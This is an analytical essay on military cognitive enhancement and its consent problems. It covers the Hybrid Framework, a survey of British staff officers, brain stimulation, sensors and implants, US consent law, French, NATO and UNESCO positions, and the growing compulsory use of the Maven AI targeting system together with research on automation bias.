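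The best-known general set of safeguards is the Hybrid Framework, which Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney proposed in 2013. They thought ordinary medical ethics was a natural starting point but fitted armies badly, because an army puts the mission ahead of the individual's welfare. Their framework has nine rules:

- the enhancement serves a legitimate military purpose;
- it is reasonably necessary for that purpose;
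- its benefits outweigh its risks;
- it respects the soldier's dignity;
- the force minimises the burdens on the soldier;
- the soldier consents;
- the force is open about what it is doing;
- the force distributes benefits and burdens fairly;
- superiors are accountable, including for bullying subordinates into accepting.

Consent is only one of the nine rules, so the others can still protect a soldier whose agreement is doubtful. But the rules do not easily settle the hardest case, in which a commander believes a device is necessary and safe but a soldier refuses it.

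Special operations forces are a hard test of such safeguards because their members are keen to try new equipment and slow to admit weakness. Gielas (2024), in *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, describes a mission-first culture in which operators hide injuries to stay with their units. She proposes that badly wounded members volunteer for medical trials of brain interfaces, but worries that they may see a trial as their last hope and play down its risks. A trial with three four-hour sessions a week for 40 weeks would also take 480 hours of their time.

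Gielas therefore recommends holding several consent sessions instead of one and presenting the information in different forms. Volunteers would also imagine in detail how controlling a device might change their lives, and repeat the exercise as the trial went on. Her proposal concerns patients, who might regain a lost ability. A healthy operator would be less desperate but would have less to gain medically, and would belong to the same culture. Repeated sessions can correct misunderstandings, but an operator who understands every risk may still agree for fear of letting the team down.

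### What staff officers think

Few researchers have asked military officers about these rules. Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) did so for *Neuroenhancements in the Military* at the Joint Services Command and Staff College in Shrivenham, England, which trains British and foreign officers for senior posts. They first held three workshops, with 8, 24 and 10 volunteers. In the last two, participants discussed imagined cases, including a pilot deciding whether to take a stimulant on a long attack mission and a soldier with an implant that others could monitor remotely.

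The officers in the workshops strongly supported the rules on necessity, dignity, and weighing benefits against risks, but only moderately supported the rule on consent. They considered remote manipulation of a soldier's mind a serious violation of dignity. They also wanted everyone on a mission to know who was enhanced and how, so that they could predict one another's behaviour. This openness is clearly useful to the military, but it would also expose anyone who had refused enhancement. The officers did not discuss the rule against bullying subordinates.

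The team then invited 1,353 people from five cohorts at the college to take an anonymous online survey, and analysed 332 responses. Respondents rated 16 statements on a seven-point scale. About 74 percent agreed that personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills, while only 31 percent agreed that the military should supply such pills to support its missions. Support for free choice was stronger for research, with 91 percent agreeing that personnel should decide freely whether to join studies of the pills and 89 percent saying the same about studies of neural implants. About 96 percent wanted personnel to know before surgery whether they could keep an implant after leaving the service.

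Officers who had deployed more often were less willing to let soldiers refuse the pills, as were those who most wanted the military to supply them. Sattler and colleagues suggest that longer experience may make officers think more in terms of hierarchy, though age could also explain the pattern. The officers most likely to want an order to take the pills obeyed may be the least sympathetic to a soldier who refuses.

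The study cannot show what soldiers in general think. Only 28 percent of those invited started the survey, nearly all respondents were mid-ranking officers, and the questions were hypothetical. The survey covered refusing an order only for pills. For implants it covered joining research, so it did not measure support for a right to refuse an implant ordered by a commander. Its most useful finding is that a large majority of these future commanders did not think discipline required soldiers to take enhancement pills on command.

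### A duty to accept enhancement

Some enhancements might protect people other than the user. Latheef and Henschke imagine a soldier choosing between a familiar weapon and a less comfortable one that would hit the enemy equally well but kill fewer civilians. The soldier ought to choose the second weapon. They argue that the same reasoning applies to a device that reliably improves decisions about whom to shoot. On this view, a soldier's dislike of the device matters much less than the life of someone who would be shot by mistake without it.

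Fatigue strengthens the practical case for enhancement, because long periods of poor sleep impair moral judgement and make errors more likely. Chatham House asks whether armies might even be obliged to enhance exhausted troops. The Tarnak Farm case can be used to argue for or against enhancement, since a stimulant could help a tired pilot notice that the gunfire below is not aimed at him, or it could make him too ready to act.

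Latheef and Henschke limit the duty to people who make life-and-death decisions and to temporary, non-invasive devices. The improvement would have to be close to certain, and serious side effects would weaken the case. Amphetamines fit these conditions poorly because they can cause aggression. Brain stimulation does not yet meet them either, since laboratory results are mixed and one commercial headset impaired working memory. The duty is therefore mostly hypothetical for now.

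Even a proven benefit would not settle who should bear the burden. A commander can often protect civilians by resting the crew, adding a second pilot or delaying the attack instead. Goodley accepts drugs when lives depend on them, when a mission is strategically exceptional, or when they only restore normal performance, but not as an excuse for poor planning. If the force exhausted its soldiers by assigning too few people, its duty to fix the schedule comes before their duty to take a pill.

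A moral duty also does not automatically give others the right to enforce it. A healthy adult may have a strong reason to donate a kidney to a dying brother, but no court should order the operation. Soldiers have accepted more control than civilians, so the military has more room to enforce their moral duties. The case for enforcement is strongest for a headset they can take off and weakest for surgery. If a safe device would clearly prevent wrongful deaths, a force could reasonably exclude people who refuse it from the relevant role, without forcing anyone to wear it.

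### Whether better cognition makes a soldier freer

Another argument for mandates is that some enhancements increase the autonomy that consent is supposed to protect. Latheef and Henschke understand autonomy as the capacity to live by one's own reasons instead of by manipulation or other distorting forces. Better memory, attention and vigilance help people make decisions, especially under the stress of combat, so a soldier who refuses a cognitive enhancement may be using their autonomy to refuse an increase in it.

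One version of the argument is that soldiers owe it to their future selves to accept the improvement. Latheef and Henschke reject this because the enhanced soldier would be the same person, not a separate victim of the refusal. They also do not think present devices would improve anyone enough that the later self should have authority over the earlier one. People are generally free to turn down an education, even though it would help them reason better.

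The argument also equates doing a task well with acting on one's own reasons. An analyst with sharper attention may find more targets per hour without getting better at asking whether the work is right, and the added ability may mainly serve the commander's purposes. Some interventions also change what a person is inclined to accept. In one experiment that Latheef and Henschke cite, electrical stimulation increased risk-taking. Whether autonomy rises with cognition depends on which ability the device improves and whether the soldier can still use it to disagree.

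An intervention that affects a soldier's judgement can also affect how the soldier decides whether to consent to it. A soldier may agree to a device and, after using it for a month, say that it should stay, but by then the device has already influenced the soldier's judgement. Fear is one reason people refuse things, so a drug that removed it could make the next dose, or the next dangerous mission, much easier to accept. The President's Council on Bioethics warned in 2003 that such drugs would risk "making men no different from the weapons they employ" (quoted in Annas and Annas, 2009, *Enhancing the Fighting Force*).

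Wolfendale argued in a separate 2008 paper that enhancements must not undermine soldiers' moral responsibility. An army's claim to fight ethically depends on its members being able to answer for what they do, and guilt and remorse also matter for soldiers' moral growth and well-being. A drug that dulled the memory of a killing might prevent trauma but also weaken remorse. Volunteers may accept risks to their own health, but their consent cannot remove this limit, which is separate from criminal liability, because the people they might harm also have an interest in their conscience.

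These concerns also apply to devices that need no surgery. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) point out in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* that a device worn on the skin may be functionally equivalent to an invasive one if it modifies cognition. This weakens the assumption that soldiers have less reason to refuse a headset than an implant. A headset is easier to remove, but that helps only if the wearer still wants to take it off and its effects stop once it is off.

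A person can still give valid consent after something has altered their mind. Coffee alters attention without invalidating consent, and a painkiller can help a patient think clearly enough to decide about an operation. In practice, the validity of consent depends on whether the person can return to an unaffected state and reconsider. A pilot who took Dexedrine on Monday can decide about Thursday's mission after the drug has worn off. For a longer-lasting device, a military could schedule breaks from its use and ask for consent again during them, with someone outside the chain of command recording the answer.

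Such breaks may not work for an implant that has become part of how a person lives. Gielas describes a woman with severe epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures and gave her the confidence to make decisions. Its developer ran into financial trouble and ended the trial, and surgeons removed the device. She grieved for it and said, "It was a part of me." Her account supports the claim that an implant can make a person more independent. It also implies that a soldier with a similar device could not judge it as something separate from themselves, and that withdrawing might mean losing what they had come to regard as part of the self.

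## Brain stimulation and brain interfaces as military equipment

As of December 2026, no armed force publicly requires its members to use a brain stimulator, a wearable brain sensor or a brain interface. The US military pays for research on all three. The best results come from patients with paralysis, epilepsy or depression. Researchers know much less about what these devices would do for healthy soldiers.

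### Stimulation through the skin

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current of one or two milliamperes between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it makes them slightly more or less likely to fire when other signals reach them. Magnetic stimulation uses pulses from a coil held against the head and can trigger firing directly, but the equipment is too bulky for most military jobs.

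In 2024 Rachel Woodham and colleagues reported one of the best recent trials of tDCS, in which 174 people with depression used a headset at home for ten weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 points with a sham device, so the current accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. Side effects were mostly mild, such as skin redness. The FDA approved the headset, made by Flow Neuroscience, for depression in December 2025.

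Air Force researchers have tested stimulation on healthy, sleep-deprived people. In 2014 Lindsey McIntire and colleagues kept 30 volunteers awake for 30 hours and gave ten transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), ten caffeine gum and ten only placebos. The tDCS group stayed more vigilant than the other two groups, though caffeine improved reaction times about as much as tDCS did. In 2021 McIntire's team stimulated the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck in 20 people and gave 20 others a sham treatment. After a night without sleep, the stimulated group multitasked better and felt less tired. Both trials were small laboratory studies. They suggest that stimulation might replace some stimulant pills, but not that it would improve a rested soldier's judgement about whom to attack.

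### Sensors for fatigue and attention

Wearable sensors estimate a person's mental state by comparing brain signals with earlier recordings. Neurable, a Boston company, sells $500 headphones with fabric EEG sensors. Its software links patterns in the signal to people's speed and accuracy on tasks, with and without distractions. When the wearer's brainwaves resemble those of someone losing focus, an app suggests a break (Sternstein, 2026, *AI-powered military neurotech*).

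Brain signals change with mental effort in healthy soldiers. In 2020 Carolina Diaz-Piedra and colleagues recorded 41 army non-commissioned officers in a driving simulator and found that theta waves, a slow brain rhythm, grew stronger on harder terrain. Neurable reports that in Air Force tests its dry sensors did not differ significantly from a laboratory system with wet electrodes on certain features of the signal. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two systems agree, and even an accurate recording may not reliably predict who will make a mistake on a mission.

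Neurable's researchers have also studied people exposed to repeated blasts. *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection* (Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues) reports that slow brain rhythms strengthened over a week of exposure, and that short-term changes peaked 10 to 15 minutes after a blast. Tiredness can also strengthen slow rhythms, so the signal alone might not distinguish a brain injury from a week of hard training.

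The sensors can also give wrong readings. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90 percent of exhausted pilots and wrongly flags 10 percent of alert ones. In a group of 100 pilots, ten of them exhausted, it would flag nine exhausted pilots and nine alert ones. If a commander grounded everyone it flagged, half of the grounded pilots would be alert.

### Interfaces without surgery

To control a machine, a brain interface must identify a specific command, which is harder than estimating the user's general state. Bone and skin blur the signals that reach the scalp. In 2025 Yidan Ding and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 21 healthy people, all experienced with such interfaces, move the fingers of a robotic hand by imagining the movement. The system chose the right finger about 81 percent of the time with two options (50 percent by chance) and 61 percent with three (33 percent by chance).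 That is impressive for a cap of electrodes, but an error rate of about one in five would make a weapon useless.

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, funded six teams to build high-precision brain interfaces for able-bodied service members through its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme. The devices were meant to read from the brain and send signals back, perhaps to control a swarm of drones. Some of the designs would still put material into the body. The research company Battelle proposed sending magnetic nanoparticles into the brain, and a team led by Rice University planned to alter nerve cells genetically so that they would respond to magnetic fields. No N3 design is publicly known to have become equipment for troops.

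### Implants

Implanted electrodes sit close enough to nerve cells to record far more detail than sensors outside the skull. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and software turned his attempts to speak into text. It got 97.5 percent of words right over more than eight months, at about 32 words a minute. This was a great gain for him, but healthy people speak several times faster.

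The safety evidence also comes from patients. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed 14 people with paralysis who had used BrainGate, a research implant, for a combined 12,203 days. They counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common was skin irritation around the connector in the scalp. Nobody died or suffered an infection inside the skull because of the device. Because the review covered only 14 patients, a complication that never appeared in it could still affect up to about 19 percent of users (the upper 95 percent confidence limit). A healthy soldier has much less to gain from an implant than a paralysed patient, who may reasonably accept that uncertainty.

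### Closed-loop systems

A closed-loop system reads brain activity, estimates the user's state and adjusts its stimulation, then repeats the cycle without the user approving each change. The stimulation acts on the brain of the same person who might want to change the system's settings.

Doctors already treat epilepsy with implants that detect abnormal brain activity and respond with electrical pulses. In a 2011 trial led by Martha Morrell, 191 people received such an implant. Seizures fell by 38 percent with the stimulation on and by 17 percent with it off. About 5 percent of patients had bleeding inside the skull, and a similar share had an infection at the implant or incision site. The patients and their doctors agreed that the device should prevent seizures.

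It is less clear what a closed-loop system should aim for in healthy people. The Air Force Research Laboratory's iNeuraLS project seeks to adjust airmen's mental states while they learn new skills, according to Jordan in *AFRL neurotechnology partnership aims to accelerate learning*. A learner might welcome help with concentration, but in combat a system designed to reduce stress might also reduce a justified doubt about an order. The user would have agreed to the system in general but not to that adjustment, and might never notice it. Adjusting mental states this way is still largely unproven, and *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a paper from October 2026, presents its scheme as a hypothesis.

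Some interfaces could act before the user has consciously decided anything. *Merging man and machine*, a legal study, contrasts two ways of firing a weapon through an implant. With an active interface, the soldier fires by imagining the push of a button. A reactive interface fires when it detects the brain's response to spotting a target, before the soldier is consciously aware of it. This is faster because it leaves out the moment in which the soldier could decide not to shoot.

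### Military projects in the United States and China

The Air Force's contract with Neurable is worth $1,200,553 and runs from June 2025 to February 2027, according to SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), a record from the US government's small-business research programme. The intended users are Air Force Special Operations Command and an air support group. Neurable plans to track attention, stress, mental fatigue and reaction time, and look for signs of mild traumatic brain injury. It may add data on heart rate, movement and the eyes.

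Neurable's plan goes well beyond pilots checking their own tiredness. It would collect EEG continuously, from hearing protection on duty and from the company's consumer headphones off duty, and give immediate feedback to both "the soldier and commander". Neurable co-founder Adam Molnar told Sternstein that the feedback is informational and centred on the user, and that the company does not aim to enforce "neurological conformity". Both descriptions could be accurate during the study, but once commanders receive the readings, they will decide how to use them.

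William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the laboratory fully informs participants before they take part in its studies and anonymises their EEG data. If the Air Force adopted the system for its stated purpose, it would have to stop anonymising the data, because a commander cannot use anonymous data to decide which pilot to rest or reassign.

Other American projects combine sensors with protective gear or treat medical conditions. The Army awarded Neurable $1,885,038 to build EEG into protective headgear and study the effects of repeated blasts, according to SBIR records. Aptima has developed a thin optical sensor that fits under a flight helmet. Halldale's *Neuro-Cognitive Monitoring for Military Aviation* reports Aptima's view that no existing product could interpret brain data in conditions as demanding as a flight deck. The Pentagon has also put $2.3 million into BrainGate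 trials for people with ALS, and a consortium it backs provided $2 million for an implant that restores sight.

Evidence about China is thinner. Gielas (2025) states in *Warfare at the speed of thought* that the United States and China are field-testing brain interfaces. That is hard to reconcile with Mantellassi and Madziwa's finding that much of the research is still confined to laboratories. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (UNIDIR, 2026), a report on military neurotechnology from the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise describes military laboratories as exploring enhancement. "Field-testing" could refer to either an EEG cap or an implant, and testing a cap would be a far smaller step.

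Mantellassi and Madziwa report that military research institutions in both countries have benefited from national brain research programmes. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, saying their biotechnology work supported the Chinese military and included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not publish evidence of a working device. China has also issued national principles for the ethical use of brain interfaces, which few countries have done. None of this documents a Chinese order requiring soldiers to wear or receive a brain interface.

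### Burdens that a tablet does not impose

Stopping pyridostigmine requires no surgery, but a brain implant requires surgery to put in and usually to remove. Removal carries its own risks, and leaving a disused device in the brain may be safer. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) treats removal and post-trial care as matters for researchers and ethics committees to plan for. An army that ordered an implant would face the question of removal for every soldier who left the service.

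Implants also need maintenance, and may still need it after the soldier has left the military and the manufacturer has closed. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, when more than 350 people had received one. Some users lost their artificial vision when parts failed and nobody could repair them. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, told Sternstein that service members should learn beforehand whether care will be available if something goes wrong. Lifelong care would also require spare parts and surgeons who know the device.

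An enemy can also hack into a connected device. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) compares the danger to known weaknesses in pacemakers and insulin pumps. Christopher Steele shares the concern. His consortium supports the sight implant, which uses AI to convert camera images into signals the brain can interpret. Giordano warned that an intruder could monitor or corrupt what the wearer sees, and that the AI could omit or delay part of the image even without an intrusion. The developers use encryption, separate hardware and limits on how far the AI can adapt. Giordano thinks a system that keeps learning may override such limits.

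Soldiers can become dependent on devices as well as drugs. The French committee warns that augmenting one function could weaken another, perhaps permanently, and that a soldier might not tolerate losing an augmentation after a mission. A pilot who relied on a fatigue monitor for years might become worse at noticing tiredness without it. The committee suggests using the rest period after a deployment to break the habit.

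Brain data may be the most immediate problem because collecting it requires no surgery. Sternstein reports that EEG can reveal epilepsy, mild cognitive impairment and a range of emotions. A commander who only wanted to know whether a sergeant was tired could learn of an illness the sergeant didn't know about. A person whose brain does not respond well to training could also lose assignments for reasons unrelated to performance. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, a 2026 study, recommends showing support personnel only minimal indicators and barring the reuse of raw EEG for discipline or employment decisions.

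Molnar said a hacker could not make sense of Neurable's data, which the company filters and encrypts. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, replied that better AI may later trace supposedly anonymous recordings back to individuals. Laboratory algorithms can already help to identify people from EEG recorded with medical caps, and someone whose recordings leak cannot change their brain as they would a password.

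American privacy law offers soldiers little protection from their superiors. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, does not cover most makers of apps and consumer wearables. Even where it applies, its rules let doctors give commanders health information the mission requires. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protect neural data in their consumer privacy laws, but those laws regulate companies, not military commanders.

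### Which consent rule applies to a device

The president can waive consent for an unapproved drug under section 1107 of title 10, but that section does not mention devices. A separate part of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and FDA regulations require consent for trials of investigational devices, with exceptions for certain life-threatening emergencies and some minimal-risk research, but not for military missions. Pentagon-funded research without consent is also banned, and the defence secretary's power to waive that ban does not remove the FDA's requirement. A soldier could therefore refuse to join a trial of an unapproved implant, and the president could not use the drug waiver to override the refusal.

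The protection is weaker once the FDA has approved a device for any purpose. Section 1107 has a rule on unapproved uses of approved drugs, such as Dexedrine, but no equivalent for devices. If an Air Force doctor issued the Flow headset to keep a healthy pilot alert, that use would be unapproved, but section 1107 would not require consent or the president's signature. Ordinary medical ethics would still favour asking for the pilot's consent. It is unsettled whether a commander could order the pilot to wear the headset, because the order would need a valid military purpose and could face other legal objections.

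Emergency authorisation can cover devices as well as drugs. Under section 1107a, soldiers may refuse an emergency-authorised device unless the president waives their right to be told they can refuse. But the FDA can authorise a product this way only for a serious or life-threatening disease or condition, so a headset that merely sharpened concentration would not qualify, though a sensor that detected nerve-agent poisoning might.

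Many wearables avoid these rules because the FDA generally does not review low-risk products sold for general wellness, such as EEG headbands for focus or relaxation. Its guidance does not treat stimulators marketed to improve memory as low-risk, because electrical stimulation could harm the user. A product's status also depends on its intended use. Neurable's headphones can be a wellness product when they estimate focus, but software that uses them to diagnose a brain injury would probably be a medical device.

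A formal study of a wellness wearable would still normally need consent under the Common Rule. After the study, a service could issue the product like a helmet and order people to wear it, subject to the usual limits on lawful orders. The device with the least outside testing may therefore be the easiest to mandate. That makes some sense for physical safety, since an EEG headband is unlikely to injure anyone, but no regulator would have checked whether its fatigue score was accurate enough to justify grounding a pilot.

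### French, NATO and UNESCO positions

The French opinion is unusually direct about when orders can override consent. The armed forces ministry published it on December 4, 2020, according to IRSEM's *Brève stratégique* (2021), a briefing from the ministry's research institute. The committee requires consent as a rule but lets commanders override this in justified cases, depending on the risk, expected benefit and situation. It notes that French troops must already accept vaccines and malaria drugs. They may refuse drugs that keep them awake, because the force can manage without them. Even in France's 2011 air campaign over Libya, 37 percent of air force pilots did not take slow-release caffeine.

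The committee also accepts that mixing augmented and unaugmented soldiers may be unsuitable for some operations. It recommends that people with the same qualifications and mission generally receive the same augmentation, unless they are medically unfit for it. This would prevent an elite from forming within a unit, but make it harder to accommodate a soldier who refuses. Commanders must always inform soldiers of the risks, even when they order an augmentation without consent.

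The Defence Ethics Committee tells the forces to seek reversibility in every case but admits that nobody can guarantee it. It rejects outright any cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will when firing, anything that would jeopardise a return to civilian life, and any augmentation whose effects nobody has researched. It also rules out genetic augmentation, a limit that would exclude the Rice team's design. None of the implants it considered was in French service in 2020.

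However, the opinion covers only augmentations that cross what the committee calls the body barrier. It leaves out virtual reality headsets and treats neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their own brain activity, as peripheral because it is non-invasive and the soldier does it knowingly. Neurable's headphones would therefore fall largely outside the opinion. Even if a soldier uses such a device knowingly, it may remain unclear whether the soldier could refuse it or who reads the data.

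The strategy NATO released in April 2024 is stricter on consent. Members commit to using human enhancement technologies on their personnel only with "explicit and informed consent", and the text makes no exception for commanders. NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, endorsed the consent principle. NATO's definition of enhancement includes technologies outside the body, such as exoskeletons and human-machine interfaces. NATO is less strict than France on reversibility, which it calls an important consideration but not a clear dividing line. It also asks members to identify risks to a person's return to civilian life, including addiction and social isolation.

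UNESCO goes furthest in protecting the right to stop. Its member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a summary by its Canadian, German and British national commissions, workers should opt in freely and be able to opt out at any time, without explicit or implicit coercion. Employers should not collect brain data outside working hours. If the recommendation applied to the Air Force, it would rule out the off-duty monitoring that Neurable has proposed. The summary covers workplaces in general and does not address soldiers. A right to opt out also protects someone wearing headphones better than someone with an implant, because leaving a programme does not reverse surgery.

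These texts give soldiers few enforceable rights. The French committee advises a minister, and NATO's principles are political commitments that member states must put into practice. The UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding either (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. France belongs to NATO, so a French commander who ordered an augmentation without consent could follow the committee's opinion while breaking NATO's principles.

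## How AI targeting aids become compulsory and what that does to judgement

US forces already use AI to help choose targets, while brain devices are mostly still in laboratories. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Pentagon leaders issued three memos that made AI harder for service members to avoid. The memos work mainly through budgets, deadlines and expectations, so a targeting aid can become compulsory even if soldiers are not individually ordered to use it.

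### Three memos

The December memo concerned office software. On December 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gave service members, civilian employees and contractors access to Google's Gemini for tasks such as writing documents and doing research. He told them to start immediately and to have AI in their "battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). By September 2026, the platform had attracted more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

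The December memo is weak evidence that the Pentagon requires AI in targeting. Hegseth did not present GenAI.mil as a way to pick targets, and a poor document drafted by a chatbot mostly wastes time. But the memo did make daily AI use a normal expectation of military work.

Hegseth's next memo covered combat as well. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that included a project to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the last steps of an attack. Several of its provisions put pressure on commands to use AI:

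- the Pentagon's AI office must measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and these figures will largely decide what gets money and what the department retires;
- exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a budget review;
- the newest AI models should reach users within 30 days of their public release;
- every service chief and combatant commander must appoint an official to lead the adoption of AI;
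- a "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

Usage figures give commanders a reason to increase use even if the software doesn't improve decisions. Measures of mission impact could correct for this, but log-ins are much easier to count. The strategy also calls for figures on deployment speed and cycle time but does not mention counting how often users catch the software's mistakes.

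The 30-day target makes the output harder for people to check. An analyst might learn over several months that a model tends to confuse water tankers with fuel trucks. An update could remove that fault and introduce another the analyst has never seen. The schedule also leaves little time for testing, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove "blockers". The board could waive the department's own testing rules, but not laws passed by Congress, such as the consent rule for unapproved drugs.

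Hegseth defended this pace by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. But the two risks fall partly on different people. American troops bear most of the danger of moving too slowly, because an enemy with faster targeting may strike first, while civilians near a target bear much of the danger of a faulty system. The strategy also applies the same judgement to every use of AI, although delaying an office assistant does far less harm than delaying missile defence, and a faulty office assistant is less likely to kill anyone.

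On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting aid, a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. Feinberg called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the services should take the new status as a signal to organise training and maintenance.

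The change could make Maven safer as well as harder to avoid. Feinberg wrote that it would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Thousands of people were already using Maven in a war, and Probasco said there was still no formal training for it. It is unclear how Feinberg's promise of rigorous testing fits with a board that can waive testing rules.

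### How Maven becomes unavoidable

The clearest order to use Maven covers routine reporting rather than targeting. In June 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) required units to file their operational situation reports through an application inside Maven from July 7. To comply, commanders "must activate" their Maven licences and have key personnel do the same. Once a unit's staff have accounts and training, they can easily start using Maven for other work.

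In October the Marine Corps extended Maven licences to all its commands, including the reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

The Army is building Maven into its training while moving units off an older system, the Command Post Computing Environment. Instructors at Fort Leavenworth planned an eight-hour course for operators and intended to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). In June, trainers went to Puerto Rico to help two support units switch before an exercise (Mission Command Center of Excellence, 2026, *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*). The Pentagon's AI chief has said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis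 systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Much of this growth is voluntary. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that "everybody wants this". Probasco also thinks Maven is growing because people like it. But popularity can add to pressure on a reluctant analyst. Once the rest of a headquarters shares one live map, an analyst who works from separate files slows everyone down. The older systems are also disappearing.

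Neither the January strategy nor the Marine Corps order makes provision for people who do not want to use the software, whereas the emergency authorisation for the anthrax vaccine included a right to refuse. The difference is partly justified, because software is equipment and does not enter the user's body. Analysts have a stronger interest in being able to do their job properly than in refusing the software. To do it properly, they need to be free to reject a nomination, take more time or consult another source without being penalised, and the strategy does not protect that freedom either.

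### From data feed to approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. The original software used computer vision, which finds and labels objects in images. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, now combines those detections with other intelligence on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, and a public demonstration by Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley show how an attack can proceed:

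1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a target that others can work on.
4. The software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, taking account of factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
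5. A person selects an option and orders the strike, then watches the result through the same system.

People used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems, according to Stanley. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If Maven saves even part of that time, analysts could check targets more carefully, or a command could use the time to process more targets.

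Large language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, explains in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that these models speed up the steps around a target but do not find it in the images. The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The analysts who rely on Maven have no say in such disputes, but they must learn how any replacement model behaves.

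Targeting has become much faster, but the most quoted figures measure different things. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which summarises an extract from Manson's book, reports that American forces went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models. GZERO Media (2026) describes the last two figures as the number of targets Maven could process, which fits the available evidence better than a count of strikes. In the war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a school in Minab. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

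The number of people involved has also fallen sharply. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison covers speed and output, so it does not establish that the smaller cell made as few mistakes. A smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

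CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" without much idea why the software had flagged each target. This case shows that a person can approve every target, as the rules require, without really judging any of them, though one person's experience cannot show how common this is.

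### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a user to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the most experienced were more balanced. The result suggests that a short course could leave operators more prone to automation bias than no course, though the study measured general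 experience with AI, not military training.

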